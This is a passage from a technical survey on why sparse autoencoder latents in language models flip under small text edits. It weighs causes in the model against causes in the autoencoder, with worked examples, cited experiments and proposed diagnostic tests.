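*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that this jump follows from the penalty on the number of active latents. The training objective adds half the squared error to a penalty of λ for each active latent, so a latent with pre-activation a that is perpendicular to the others is worth using only when a²/2 exceeds λ. The threshold is therefore √(2λ), and a threshold of 1.00 corresponds to λ = 0.5. At a pre-activation of 1.05, keeping the latent adds 0.50 to the objective and dropping it adds 0.55. The two descriptions of the activation score almost equally well, yet one includes the latent at 1.05 and the other omits it. A trained SAE learns its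 thresholds, so they need not equal √(2λ), but keeping or dropping a latent near its threshold still makes little difference to the objective.

### Competition for a place in the top k

In a TopK SAE, the distance to a flip depends on the other latents. Let latent i be in the last place that the SAE keeps, and latent j be in the next place. They swap when j's pre-activation overtakes i's, and the shortest movement that causes this has length

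(a_i − a_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

If latents i and j have pre-activations of 1.05 and 1.00, and their encoder rows are perpendicular with length 1, the smallest change to the activation that swaps which one is active has length 0.05/√2, or about 0.035. Moving the activation slightly more than 0.05 along w_j also swaps them. In that case, i's pre-activation stays at 1.05, and i switches off only because the autoencoder limits how many latents can be active. The rise in j may still reflect a real change in the model.

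Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, worked out how large the jump is when a network applies the same rule to its own units. At the moment of the swap, the two pre-activations have a common value, a*. In an SAE, the contribution a*d_i disappears and a*d_j appears, where d_i and d_j are the decoder columns. The rebuilt activation therefore jumps by

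a* (d_j − d_i).

If both columns have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the jump has length a*√(2 − 2c). This is 1.41a* for perpendicular columns but only 0.14a* for columns with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The second case still counts as two flips, although the reconstructed activation hardly changes.

A smaller k makes each jump larger, because the smallest latent value kept is then higher. It should also make swaps rarer. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the input's direction almost always changes which units are in the top k. Their proof requires, roughly, that the layer keeps many more units than its input has dimensions. A typical TopK SAE for GPT-2 keeps 64 latents for an activation with 768 dimensions, so their result doesn't cover it. How often its latents swap has to be measured, for example by counting latents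 lost near the cut-off, as Huang and colleagues do.

### Dictionary entries that overlap

Flips also become easier when two entries in the dictionary point in similar directions. Suppose an activation is the sum of two entries of length 1, h = d₁ + d₂, so that both latents should have a value of 1. To switch off the second latent, an edit only has to remove the part of d₂ that d₁ can't represent, which has length √(1 − c²), where c is again the cosine between the two entries. The first latent then represents the rest of d₂.

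| Cosine between the entries | Movement that takes the second latent from 1 to 0 | First latent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.99 |

These figures assume that there is no sparsity penalty and that the latents take the values that best reconstruct the activation. If the two entries are identical, any split of the total between them reconstructs the activation equally well.

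Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general bound for SAEs that penalize the sum of the latent values. They compare the encoder with the *best sparse code*, meaning the latent values that minimize the penalized error for a given dictionary. Let D_A contain the decoder columns of the active latents and D_I those of the inactive ones. The bound on how fast the best code can change as h moves scales with

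‖D_Iᵀ D_A‖ / λ_min(D_Aᵀ D_A).

The numerator measures how much the inactive entries overlap with the active ones. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between active entries. For two active entries, the denominator is 1 − c, which equals 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the three rows of the table. As the two entries become more alike, the denominator approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

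The encoder must approximate this unstable target with a single weighted sum per latent. To give the exact values in the two-entry example, the encoder would need rows of length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. Longer rows reduce the distance to every flip, because ‖w‖ is in the denominator of the distance formula. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training limits the size of the weights, so the encoder often can't match the target at all. They use the term *feature starvation* for the result, in which the affected latents end up below zero on every input and stay there.

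The researchers tested this on synthetic activations built from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. They made each direction by mixing a random direction with a shared one, which let them set the typical cosine between directions, or *coherence*. At a coherence of 0, every kind of SAE they tried worked reasonably well, and few latents died. At 0.9, 97.7% of the latents died in a TopK SAE with 16 active latents, compared with 40.9% in the researchers' own design, which penalizes squared latent values and adjusts the sparsity penalty for each latent.

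This is good evidence that overlap disrupts SAEs, but only indirect evidence about flips, because the test measured reconstruction and counted dead latents, which can't flip. The researchers left out the usual methods for reviving dead latents, so an ordinary TopK SAE would probably have fewer of them.

Some real dictionaries contain near-duplicates. In a TopK SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Pythia 70M, with 32 latents active at once, the most similar pair of entries had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Such pairs seem uncommon, since the 90th percentile of their coherence measure was only 0.33. On Llama 3.1 8B, the highest cosine similarity rounded to 1.000.

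The penalty on squared values also guarantees that when the activation moves by some distance, the best code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times that distance, where λ₂ is the penalty's weight. With the λ₂ of 0.0001 used for Llama, the code can change by up to 35 times as much as the activation, so the guarantee rules out jumps but still allows very large changes. It also applies only to the best code, which the trained encoder may not reach, and a latent with a small value can still fall smoothly to zero.

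### General latents that give way to specific ones

Feature absorption can make a general latent switch on or off when a more specific feature changes. Suppose a model represents mathematics and algebra along perpendicular directions v_m and v_a, and every algebra text also has the mathematics feature. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to be active on an algebra text. If the algebra latent points along v_m + v_a, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself. The error is the same but the sparsity penalty is lower by λ, so training favors an algebra latent that has absorbed part of the mathematics feature.

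The mathematics latent now has to stay off on algebra texts. An encoder row of v_m − v_a achieves this, because the pre-activation is then the strength of mathematics minus the strength of algebra:

| Text | Mathematics | Algebra | Pre-activation of the mathematics latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problem | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Algebra problem | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Algebra problem after an edit | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

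With a threshold of 0.5, the edit in the last row switches on the mathematics latent, although the strength of the mathematics feature stays at 1. The flip follows a real change in algebra, but it is an artifact if we read it as a change in mathematics. Absorption could explain some flips in latents with broad labels, even if it wasn't the main cause of the losses that Bolik and colleagues saw.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern in image models, which process a picture as a grid of patches. SAEs often divide one concept among several latents. For example, the latent for grass can be inactive on some patches of a lawn, where other latents are active instead. Two neighboring patches of lawn are a little like a text before and after a small edit, because their content is nearly the same but their latents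 can differ.

They trace part of this to the training objective, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of every image would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss does not reward an SAE for using the same latent across a region. Adding a term that rewards agreement between neighboring patches improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On a real image model, the latents also matched labeled concepts better, but reconstruction was worse, mainly for fine detail.

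This supports the view that many of the holes come from the SAE. It doesn't show that all of them do, because the image model may represent two patches of grass differently.

### One pass instead of the best code

The encoder can choose the wrong latents even with a perfect dictionary. The *amortization gap* is the difference between the code an encoder computes in one pass and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. An encoder applies one learned rule to all inputs. Iterative methods are slower but more accurate because they solve a separate problem for each activation.

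For example, suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The encoder's rows point along the same three directions, and every feature that is present has a strength of 1.

| Features present | Pre-activations | Latents under ReLU | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

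Adding the second feature halves the first latent's activation, although the first feature is as strong as before. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6, the first latent would switch off and the second would stay off.

Zhu and colleagues show that the standard encoders perform only the first step of an iterative method for finding the best code. The next step compares the reconstructed activation with the real one and adds back what is missing. Under ReLU, the first two latents in the example rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.875, approaching the correct value of 1. An SAE stops after the first step. Training its weights makes that step more accurate but can't remove the problem entirely.

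O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for ReLU encoders. Suppose N features share M dimensions, where M is smaller than N, and at least two features can be present together. The proof has four steps:

1. Give the encoder each feature on its own. The matching latent's pre-activation must equal the feature's strength, and every other pre-activation must be zero or less.
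2. Now combine two features. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so their pre-activations add. Both matching latents must still have the right values, so neither feature can contribute anything to the other's latent.
3. This holds for every pair. If we list the N single-feature inputs as rows and the N latents as columns, the only non-zero entries are on the diagonal, and the N rows are independent of each other.
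4. All the inputs passed through M dimensions, so at most M rows can be independent. Since M is smaller than N, no such encoder exists.

An iterative method can recover the features under the theorem's conditions, so the errors come from the encoder. But the theorem shows only that the encoder will give wrong values for some combination of features, and O'Neill and colleagues accept that a one-pass encoder can still be right on most inputs of a particular kind.

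Their experiments suggest that the gap is moderate on typical data. They generated activations from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and scored each method by the correlation between its latents and the true feature strengths. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimizing the code for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest. The larger encoders had a slightly greater advantage with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

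On GPT-2, the results were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write a label for each of 500 latents per method and tested how well the labels predicted where the latents were active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, but about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and the iterative method. They suspect they did not tune the iterative method well enough. They did not test JumpReLU or TopK SAEs, whose cut-offs could turn a moderate error in a value into a flip.

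A more accurate code isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. In the three-feature example, a later unit that reads the first feature's direction also receives 0.5 when the second feature is added. The encoder's value of 0.5 matches that unit's input, while the best code's value of 1 matches the feature's strength. Some researchers therefore prefer simple encoders, which are less likely to extract information that the model can't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the activation itself results from many rounds of computation. If they are right, later layers may recover more than a single weighted sum can, and the one-pass code understates what the model can read.

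### Retraining the autoencoder

If we train two SAEs on the same model, any difference between them must come from the SAEs, not the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at once. The training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

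The researchers counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own decoder column. About 52% of latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Stability is different from fragility, since a latent could reappear in every SAE and still flip whenever someone edits the text.

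The two properties may be related, though. Automatic labels for unstable latents tended to describe surface details, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these labels, compared with 11% of those for stable latents. We expect a change of wording to flip latents of this kind.

Unstable latents also had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did more damage to the rebuilt activation and to the model's predictions when given that activation. So if flips are concentrated in unstable latents, many flips may correspond to a small change in what the model computes.

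The share of unstable latents depends strongly on the type of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
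| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

ReLU SAEs, which have no jumps, were by far the most reproducible but also the least accurate. More training didn't solve the problem for TopK, whose unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

**Shared subspaces.** As a group, the unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they cover in one SAE also account well for the unstable latents in another, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different SAEs often find the same region of the activation space but divide it differently.

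A synthetic test shows how the autoencoder can produce flips. The test used activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The learned latents covered the plane, but their directions within it differed between SAEs.

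The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the shared region there is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so we should expect considerable agreement between SAEs by chance. However, a classifier trained to recognize unstable latents in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which suggests that the region is distinctive. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

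**Different latents on the same input.** *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines whether two SAEs also agree on which latents are active. It calls an SAE *identifiable* if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latent values, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The authors matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and computed the Jaccard overlap J, which Karne used for paraphrases.

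For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, J was 0.40, so about 57% of the latents active in one SAE had an active counterpart in the other. For Karne's paraphrases, J was 0.63. Retraining the SAE can therefore change the active latents at least as much as rewording the sentence does. The comparison is rough because the models and SAEs differ, and because one-to-one matching pairs even latents that have no close counterpart.

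Nelson and colleagues tried to improve this by adding three changes. They first let latents take negative values, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed, so that one latent can cover both ends of a direction. They then penalized overlap between entries that are active together, and finally replaced the one-pass encoder with a five-step one. They also computed codes from each dictionary with a separate iterative solver.

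| SAE | Synthetic data: encoder | Synthetic data: solver | Pythia: encoder | Pythia: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| With five-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On synthetic data, the results fit the amortization gap. Once negative values had made the dictionaries similar, the solver found nearly the same latents in both, while the one-pass encoder did not. The five-step encoder closed this gap. But on Pythia, the solver's latents agreed less across SAEs than the encoder's did in every row, and the five-step encoder reduced agreement further. The encoder alone therefore can't explain the differences between real SAEs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly in how training searches for a dictionary.

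They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct activations well and the entries they use together are close to perpendicular. The second condition requires that, for any values z on the latents active in either of two inputs, the squared length of Dz is within a fraction δ of the squared length of z. For two entries with a cosine of c, δ is at least c, so near-duplicates that are active together badly violate this condition. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error goes to zero. On Pythia, the squared error was 15 to 18% of the activation's squared length.

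### When an equally good dictionary shows no flip

An edit can flip a latent in one code but not in another that is equally accurate. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even within one dictionary, using two pairs of entries that span the same plane. Suppose pair A points along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and pair B points along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), all scaled to length 1. An edit moves the activation from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). Either pair reconstructs both points exactly, but the edit turns off the second latent in pair B and leaves both latents in pair A on.

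| Activation | Latents of pair A | Latents of pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit: (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| After the edit: (1, 0.5) | 1, 0.5 | 1.12, 0 |

Both pairs reconstruct both activations exactly, using at most two latents. With pair A, one latent weakens by half and nothing flips, while with pair B, one latent switches off and the other becomes stronger. If the choice between A and B depends on random starting weights, the flip seems to reflect the SAE rather than the model.

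A defender of the latents can reply that A and B describe the same movement in different coordinates. In both cases, the rebuilt activation changes by (0, −0.5), exactly as the real one did. On this view, the flip in B is no more an error than the lack of a flip in A. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding about shared subspaces makes it plausible that some differences between real SAEs are of this kind.

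The reply works only if both pairs reconstruct the same movement. Suppose the second latent of pair A had a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6. It would fall to zero after the edit, and A's reconstructed activation would change by (0, −1), twice the real movement. The two pairs would then reconstruct different movements, and a change of coordinates couldn't account for the difference.

Even when the reply succeeds, we can conclude from a flip only that the activation moved within the plane, not that a feature disappeared. Nelson and colleagues argue that this matters for anyone who wants to find the model's actual mechanism, because two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be right.

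Which description is better may depend on how later parts of the model use the activation. Suppose a later ReLU unit has the weights (−0.5, 1). The edit lowers its input from 0.5 to 0, so the unit switches off together with B's latent, while A shows no flip. If the weights are instead (0, 1), the unit's input falls from 1 to 0.5, just as A's second latent does, and B's flip makes the change look larger than it is. If they are (1, 0), the unit's input doesn't change, and B's flip is an artifact for that unit.

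## Tests that could separate a brittle model from a faulty dictionary

A flip looks the same whether the model or the SAE causes it, so researchers have to change one at a time and check whether the flip remains. If it disappears when only the SAE changes, the SAE probably caused it. If retrained copies of the model respond to the same edit, the model has probably learned a pattern from the data.

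Eight tests use this logic. The table shows the results we should expect from each if the edit reversed a non-robust feature, if it exploited a model quirk or interference, and if the SAE produced the flip.

| Test | Held fixed | Non-robust feature | Quirk or interference | Decomposition artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how far h moves along the latent's direction | Model and SAE | About as far as when the feature normally comes or goes | Far, perhaps with other unusual movement | Hardly at all |
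| Transplant that movement into the unedited run | Text and model | Later layers react as usual | Later layers react, perhaps unusually | Little or no reaction |
| Replace the encoder with a sparse solver | Activations and dictionary | Flip remains | Flip may remain or vanish | Flip vanishes if the encoder is at fault |
| Retrain the SAE | Model and edit | Matching latents flip | Matching latents flip | Flips differ between SAEs |
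| Retrain the model | Training data and edit | Copies respond too | Copies respond only if the data determine the overlaps | No copy responds, nor does the original |
| Train a fresh model on relabeled edits | Edited texts and their labels | Better than chance on ordinary text | No better than chance if the weakness is accidental | No better than chance, with independent test labels |
| Train the model adversarially | Training text and SAE method | Fewer flips | Fewer flips | About as many flips |
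| Plant known features | The true features | The feature changes and the network responds | The network responds, but the feature hasn't changed | Neither changes |

No published study appears to have run most of these tests on latents flipped by an edit to the input. Several have run parts of the tests, or have run them on unedited inputs.

### Measuring and transplanting the movement

The cheapest test needs no intervention. Researchers run the model on the original and edited texts, subtract one activation from the other to get Δh, and calculate how far it extends along the latent's decoder column d, scaled to length 1. They then compare this distance with the usual difference between ordinary inputs on which the latent is on and those on which it is off:

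share of the usual gap = |Δh·d| / (average h·d when on − average h·d when off)

A share near 1 means the edit moved the activation about as far as adding or removing the feature normally does. A share near 0 suggests that the latent was close to its cut-off, or that its encoder row responded to movement in another direction.

Huang and colleagues made a similar measurement on the encoder's side. One rare latent in their TopK SAE ranked 128th, the last rank the SAE keeps, with a pre-activation 0.022 above the cut-off. A paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved it to 155th, which turned it off. A small change can therefore flip a latent, but we can't tell from a pre-activation whether the activation moved along d.

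The flip may be faithful even if the share is small, because a unit in a later layer may be close to its own threshold. It may also be an artifact despite a large share, if the later layers don't use that direction. The comparison relies on the latent to sort ordinary inputs into "on" and "off", so it is less reliable when the latent sorts them poorly.

**Transplanting the movement.** To test whether the later layers respond to the movement along d, researchers can run the original text and add the vector (Δh·d)d to the activation at the latent's position, changing nothing else. They can then compare the effect with that of equally large differences along d in ordinary text. They can also subtract the vector in the edited run to see whether the output goes back towards the original.

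Li and colleagues' setup would suit this test well. They add "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the latents at the end of that prompt, so the movement to transplant is at a single position and the model's next words summarize the text.

If there is no reaction, the flip is probably an artifact, although duplicate features and plateaus can hide a reaction, as they can when researchers delete a latent. A normal reaction is good evidence against an artifact, but it doesn't show that the feature itself changed, since interference from many weak features can cause the same movement and reaction. To look for a quirk, researchers would also have to transplant all of Δh and check whether it activates neurons that ordinary text leaves inactive.

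The result can also depend on which output researchers measure. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a model that analyzes signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. One latent responded to bright events with little noise. Setting it to zero changed the error in the neutrino's estimated direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for control latents. Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the estimate by 56°. But a second output, trained to predict the size of the error, did depend on the latent. A flip in this latent would therefore count as an artifact if we measured only the direction estimate, but as faithful if we measured the error estimate.

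The same researchers altered the detector signals and ran them through the model again. Adding artificial noise raised the latent for noisy events and lowered the one for bright, clean events, consistent with their labels. But they tested altered inputs and interventions separately, and didn't search for the most damaging alterations. The closest result on attacked inputs comes from Stevinson and colleagues' experiment on CLIP, which passed the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activation onward through the model, not just the movement along one latent's direction.

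### Replacing the encoder or the whole SAE

An iterative solver finds the best sparse code for an activation using the SAE's dictionary but not its encoder. If a latent stays on after the edit in the solver's code but turns off in the SAE's, the encoder caused the flip. If the latent turns off in both, either the activation really changed or the dictionary is at fault, because the solver uses the same dictionary, including its overlapping entries and absorbed features.

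Interference can make this test misleading. When an edit weakly activates many overlapping features, a solver may represent the change using those features and leave the target's latent off, while the SAE turns it on. A later unit in the model that takes a simple weighted sum makes the same error as the SAE, so the test can wrongly suggest that the fault is specific to the encoder.

The solver also needs a comparable sparsity penalty, because a stricter one removes weak latents and so causes additional flips. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) shows that if the best code uses at most s entries and the unused entries are far enough from becoming active, the best code after a small perturbation still uses at most s entries, even with a slightly different dictionary. This limits how many latents can switch on, but not which of the active ones can switch off.

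A better solver can also fit noise. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. The matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations better than the other types, but its latents matched the true features poorly. With the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its match with the features got worse, which suggests that it was fitting interference between features. These SAEs learned their dictionaries by matching pursuit, so the problem may be smaller when a solver uses an existing dictionary.

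O'Neill and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues compared encoders with solvers, but they didn't examine flips caused by edits to a text.

Another option is to train several SAEs on the same model, match their latents by decoder column, and test each SAE with the same input edit. If only some of the matching latents flip, the difference must come from the SAEs. But this test can't distinguish a non-robust feature from a quirk, because both are properties of the model.

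Agreement between SAEs is only weak evidence that a flip is faithful, since SAEs of the same design can share a fault. Disagreement can also mislead, because an edit that a search chose for flipping a latent in one SAE should work less well on the others, even if all of them are equally accurate. Researchers could avoid the second problem by using ordinary paraphrases, or by searching for edits on one set of SAEs and counting flips on another.

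Many latents have no counterpart to compare them with, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for TopK SAEs. For these, researchers can compare how the reconstructed activation changes. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs and found a latent for bright, clean events in all of them. That latent met their full validation criteria in three SAEs, while the latent for noisy events met them in only one.

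Training methods that make SAEs more consistent would make this test easier to run. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. More latents then recurred across three training runs, and steering succeeded about twice as often. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) adjusted each latent's bias during training to control how often it was active. They proved that a simplified version of this method recovers every true feature when the activations follow their statistical model. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, their method learned more consistent latents than the methods they compared it with.

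### Changing the model

Researchers can train copies of the model on the same data from different starting weights to separate a non-robust feature from a quirk. It is simplest to compare the copies' outputs, much as JS_Δ does for image classifiers, because training a new SAE for each copy would add another source of variation. Researchers could first use the transplant to find an output that the latent's movement affects, such as the model's preference for formal words, and then check whether the edit changes the same output in the copies.

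As with image classifiers, an edit that also affects the copies suggests a pattern in the data, while one that affects only the original suggests a quirk of the original. A response may also mean that the edit changed the meaning of the text, so people need to check the edits first. Interference between features can produce either result, because it transfers to the copies when the data determine which features overlap.

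Li and colleagues applied their edits to other language models, but those models differed in design and training, and the comparison covered whole sets of latents, so it can't show whether a particular latent tracks a quirk. Retraining a large language model several times is very expensive, so researchers would probably have to run this test on small models.

**Relabeling the edited texts.** The experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on "wrong" labels can be adapted to a latent:

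1. Take texts on which the latent is off, find an edit to each that switches it on, and label the edited texts "on".
2. Take an equal number of texts on which it is on, find edits that switch it off, and label them "off".
3. Train a fresh classifier on the edited texts alone.
4. Test it on ordinary, unedited texts.

The original content of every training text points to the wrong label. A classifier that learns only from this content should score below 50% on a balanced test set. To score above 50%, it has to learn something from the edits that also predicts the property in ordinary text.

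The test labels shouldn't come from the latent. Suppose the encoder wrongly responds to fragments of code. The edits would insert such fragments, the classifier would learn to recognize them, and it would correctly predict when the latent is on in ordinary text, even if the model doesn't use the fragments. Labels from human readers, or from the word that comes next in the text, would avoid this problem.

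Text adds another difficulty because a classifier can memorize an inserted word such as "UITableView", so the words used in the training edits shouldn't appear in the test texts. Even a clear success would show only that the edits contain a useful pattern. Researchers would still need the transplant to show that the original model uses it. No one appears to have tried this experiment with SAE latents.

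**Adversarial training.** One test is to adversarially train the model, then train a new SAE on it in the same way as the original. Latents should flip less often than before if the flips come mainly from the model's brittleness, and about as often if they come mainly from the SAE.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* gives an example of the first result in a toy network whose features are known. An attack on an ordinary network activated many interfering features at once, while in an adversarially trained network the attacked input activated about as few features as the original. The experiment used no SAE, so the difference came from the networks.

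Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 that would be a good starting point for testing a language model, but didn't count flips, and the copies differ in more than robustness. Both chose the right name to complete a sentence over 99% of the time, but the robust copy's score on a task about which years come later fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

The two copies worked differently even on the name task, where recovering 95% of the behavior took about 16,000 of the model's internal connections in the ordinary copy and 2,000 in the robust one. If the robust copy had fewer flips, it might have lost its brittle features, or its activations might have become easier for the autoencoder to decompose. Elimadi's training also protected against slight shifts in the token vectors, whereas an edit to a text replaces a whole token.

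Some flips should remain regardless. Allen-Zhu and Li found that perturbations that fool adversarially trained image classifiers look more like real images, so a latent that responds to one may reflect a real change in the picture.

### Benchmarks with planted features

In an artificial model, researchers choose the true features and can check directly whether one changed. SynthSAEBench is the most detailed benchmark built on such a model. Its standard version has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are present at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form a hierarchy, so a feature like "golden retriever" can appear only when "dog" does.

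Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88 on the F1 score, which combines the two, while classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.97. A latent with a precision and recall of 0.88 is wrong about one time in eight when it is on, and misses about one in eight of the feature's occurrences.

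These errors occur without any adversarial edit, and a mistaken theory of how models store features can't explain them, because the activations really are sums of feature directions. When the features varied more in strength, F1 fell for every type of SAE, since weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from interference. Weak occurrences are also the easiest for a small edit to push across a cut-off.

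Part of the problem is that the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to give each feature its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse results, even though its SAEs had as many latents as there were features. It put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Three types of SAE reproduced 67 to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in one of two settings. These results suggest that how well an SAE reconstructs activations is weak evidence that its latents track features.

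*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether common measures of SAE quality rise and fall with true quality. Measures of robustness need the same check, because an SAE whose latents rarely flip might track the planted features well or might just respond to very little.

These benchmarks generate activations but have no later layers, so they can show whether a latent tracks a planted feature but not whether a network uses it. The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, and of Gorton and Lewis, do have known features and an output, but both groups trained SAEs only on their larger image models. A study could combine the two by training an SAE on a toy network, searching for edits that flip its latents, and recording for each flip whether the planted feature changed and whether the output did.

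This would show how often each cause occurs in that network. It would also show how often the other tests identify the cause correctly, which no one can check in a real language model. The proportions might not carry over to real models, since nobody knows how crowded or correlated their features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum standard that a good SAE should meet, and warn that real networks may have properties no one has thought to include.

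### A worked diagnosis

In an example with invented numbers, a latent labeled "legal text" has a threshold of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 0.63 on a clause from a contract. Replacing "pursuant to" with "under" lowers the pre-activation to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the latent's value drops from 0.63 to zero.

The decoder column d has length 1. The encoder row is w = d − 0.3u, where u is the direction of a second feature, perpendicular to d and absent from the original text. The edit moves the activation by −0.12 along d and by 0.20 along u, so

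Δa = −0.12 − (0.3 × 0.20) = −0.18.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along d | 0.12, when the usual gap between "on" and "off" is 0.80 | The feature weakened by 15% of the gap |
| Transplant | The model's preference for formal words falls by 0.06, as it does for the same movement in ordinary text | The later layers use the feature |
| Sparse solver with the same cut-off | 0.63 before the edit and 0.51 after it | The latent should have stayed on |
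| Four retrained models | The edit lowers the same preference by 0.05 to 0.08 in every copy | The models share this sensitivity |

The model and the dictionary both contributed to the latent's fragility. The model has a feature that depends on formal wording, and the edit weakened it. The later layers responded normally and retrained models share the sensitivity, so the sensitivity is unlikely to be a quirk. But the weakening alone would have left the latent on at 0.51. It switched off because the encoder also responded to the second feature, and the cut-off then turned a change of 0.12 into one of 0.63.

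The model became less inclined towards formal wording, but the feature did not disappear. A researcher who concluded that it had would overestimate the effect on the output by a factor of about five.

Other results would have changed the diagnosis. If the transplant had changed nothing and there had been no sign of a duplicate or a plateau, the whole flip would look like an artifact. If the transplant had worked but no retrained model had responded to the edit, a quirk would be the better explanation.

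### How training for robustness can hide a brittle model

If fragile latents are a fault, an obvious remedy is to train SAEs whose latents flip less. Huang and colleagues do this for TopK SAEs with pairs of texts that are paraphrases of each other. Suppose latent i is active on the original text, and its pre-activation on the paraphrase is a′. Let B be a weighted average of the pre-activations of the latents that narrowly miss the top k on the paraphrase, with more weight on the highest. The training objective gains a penalty proportional to

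max(0, γ − (a′ − B)),

where γ is the desired margin. The penalty is zero when the latent beats its closest competitors by at least γ.

On texts not used to design it, the new method raised the share of paraphrases on which a rare latent stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%. Reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. On the texts used to choose between methods, the new method raised the share by 12.3 points, while a simpler penalty that encourages similar sets of active latents raised it by 7.1. Forcing a wide gap at the cut-off made rare latents less stable and roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error. In other models, the new method raised the share by only 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B.

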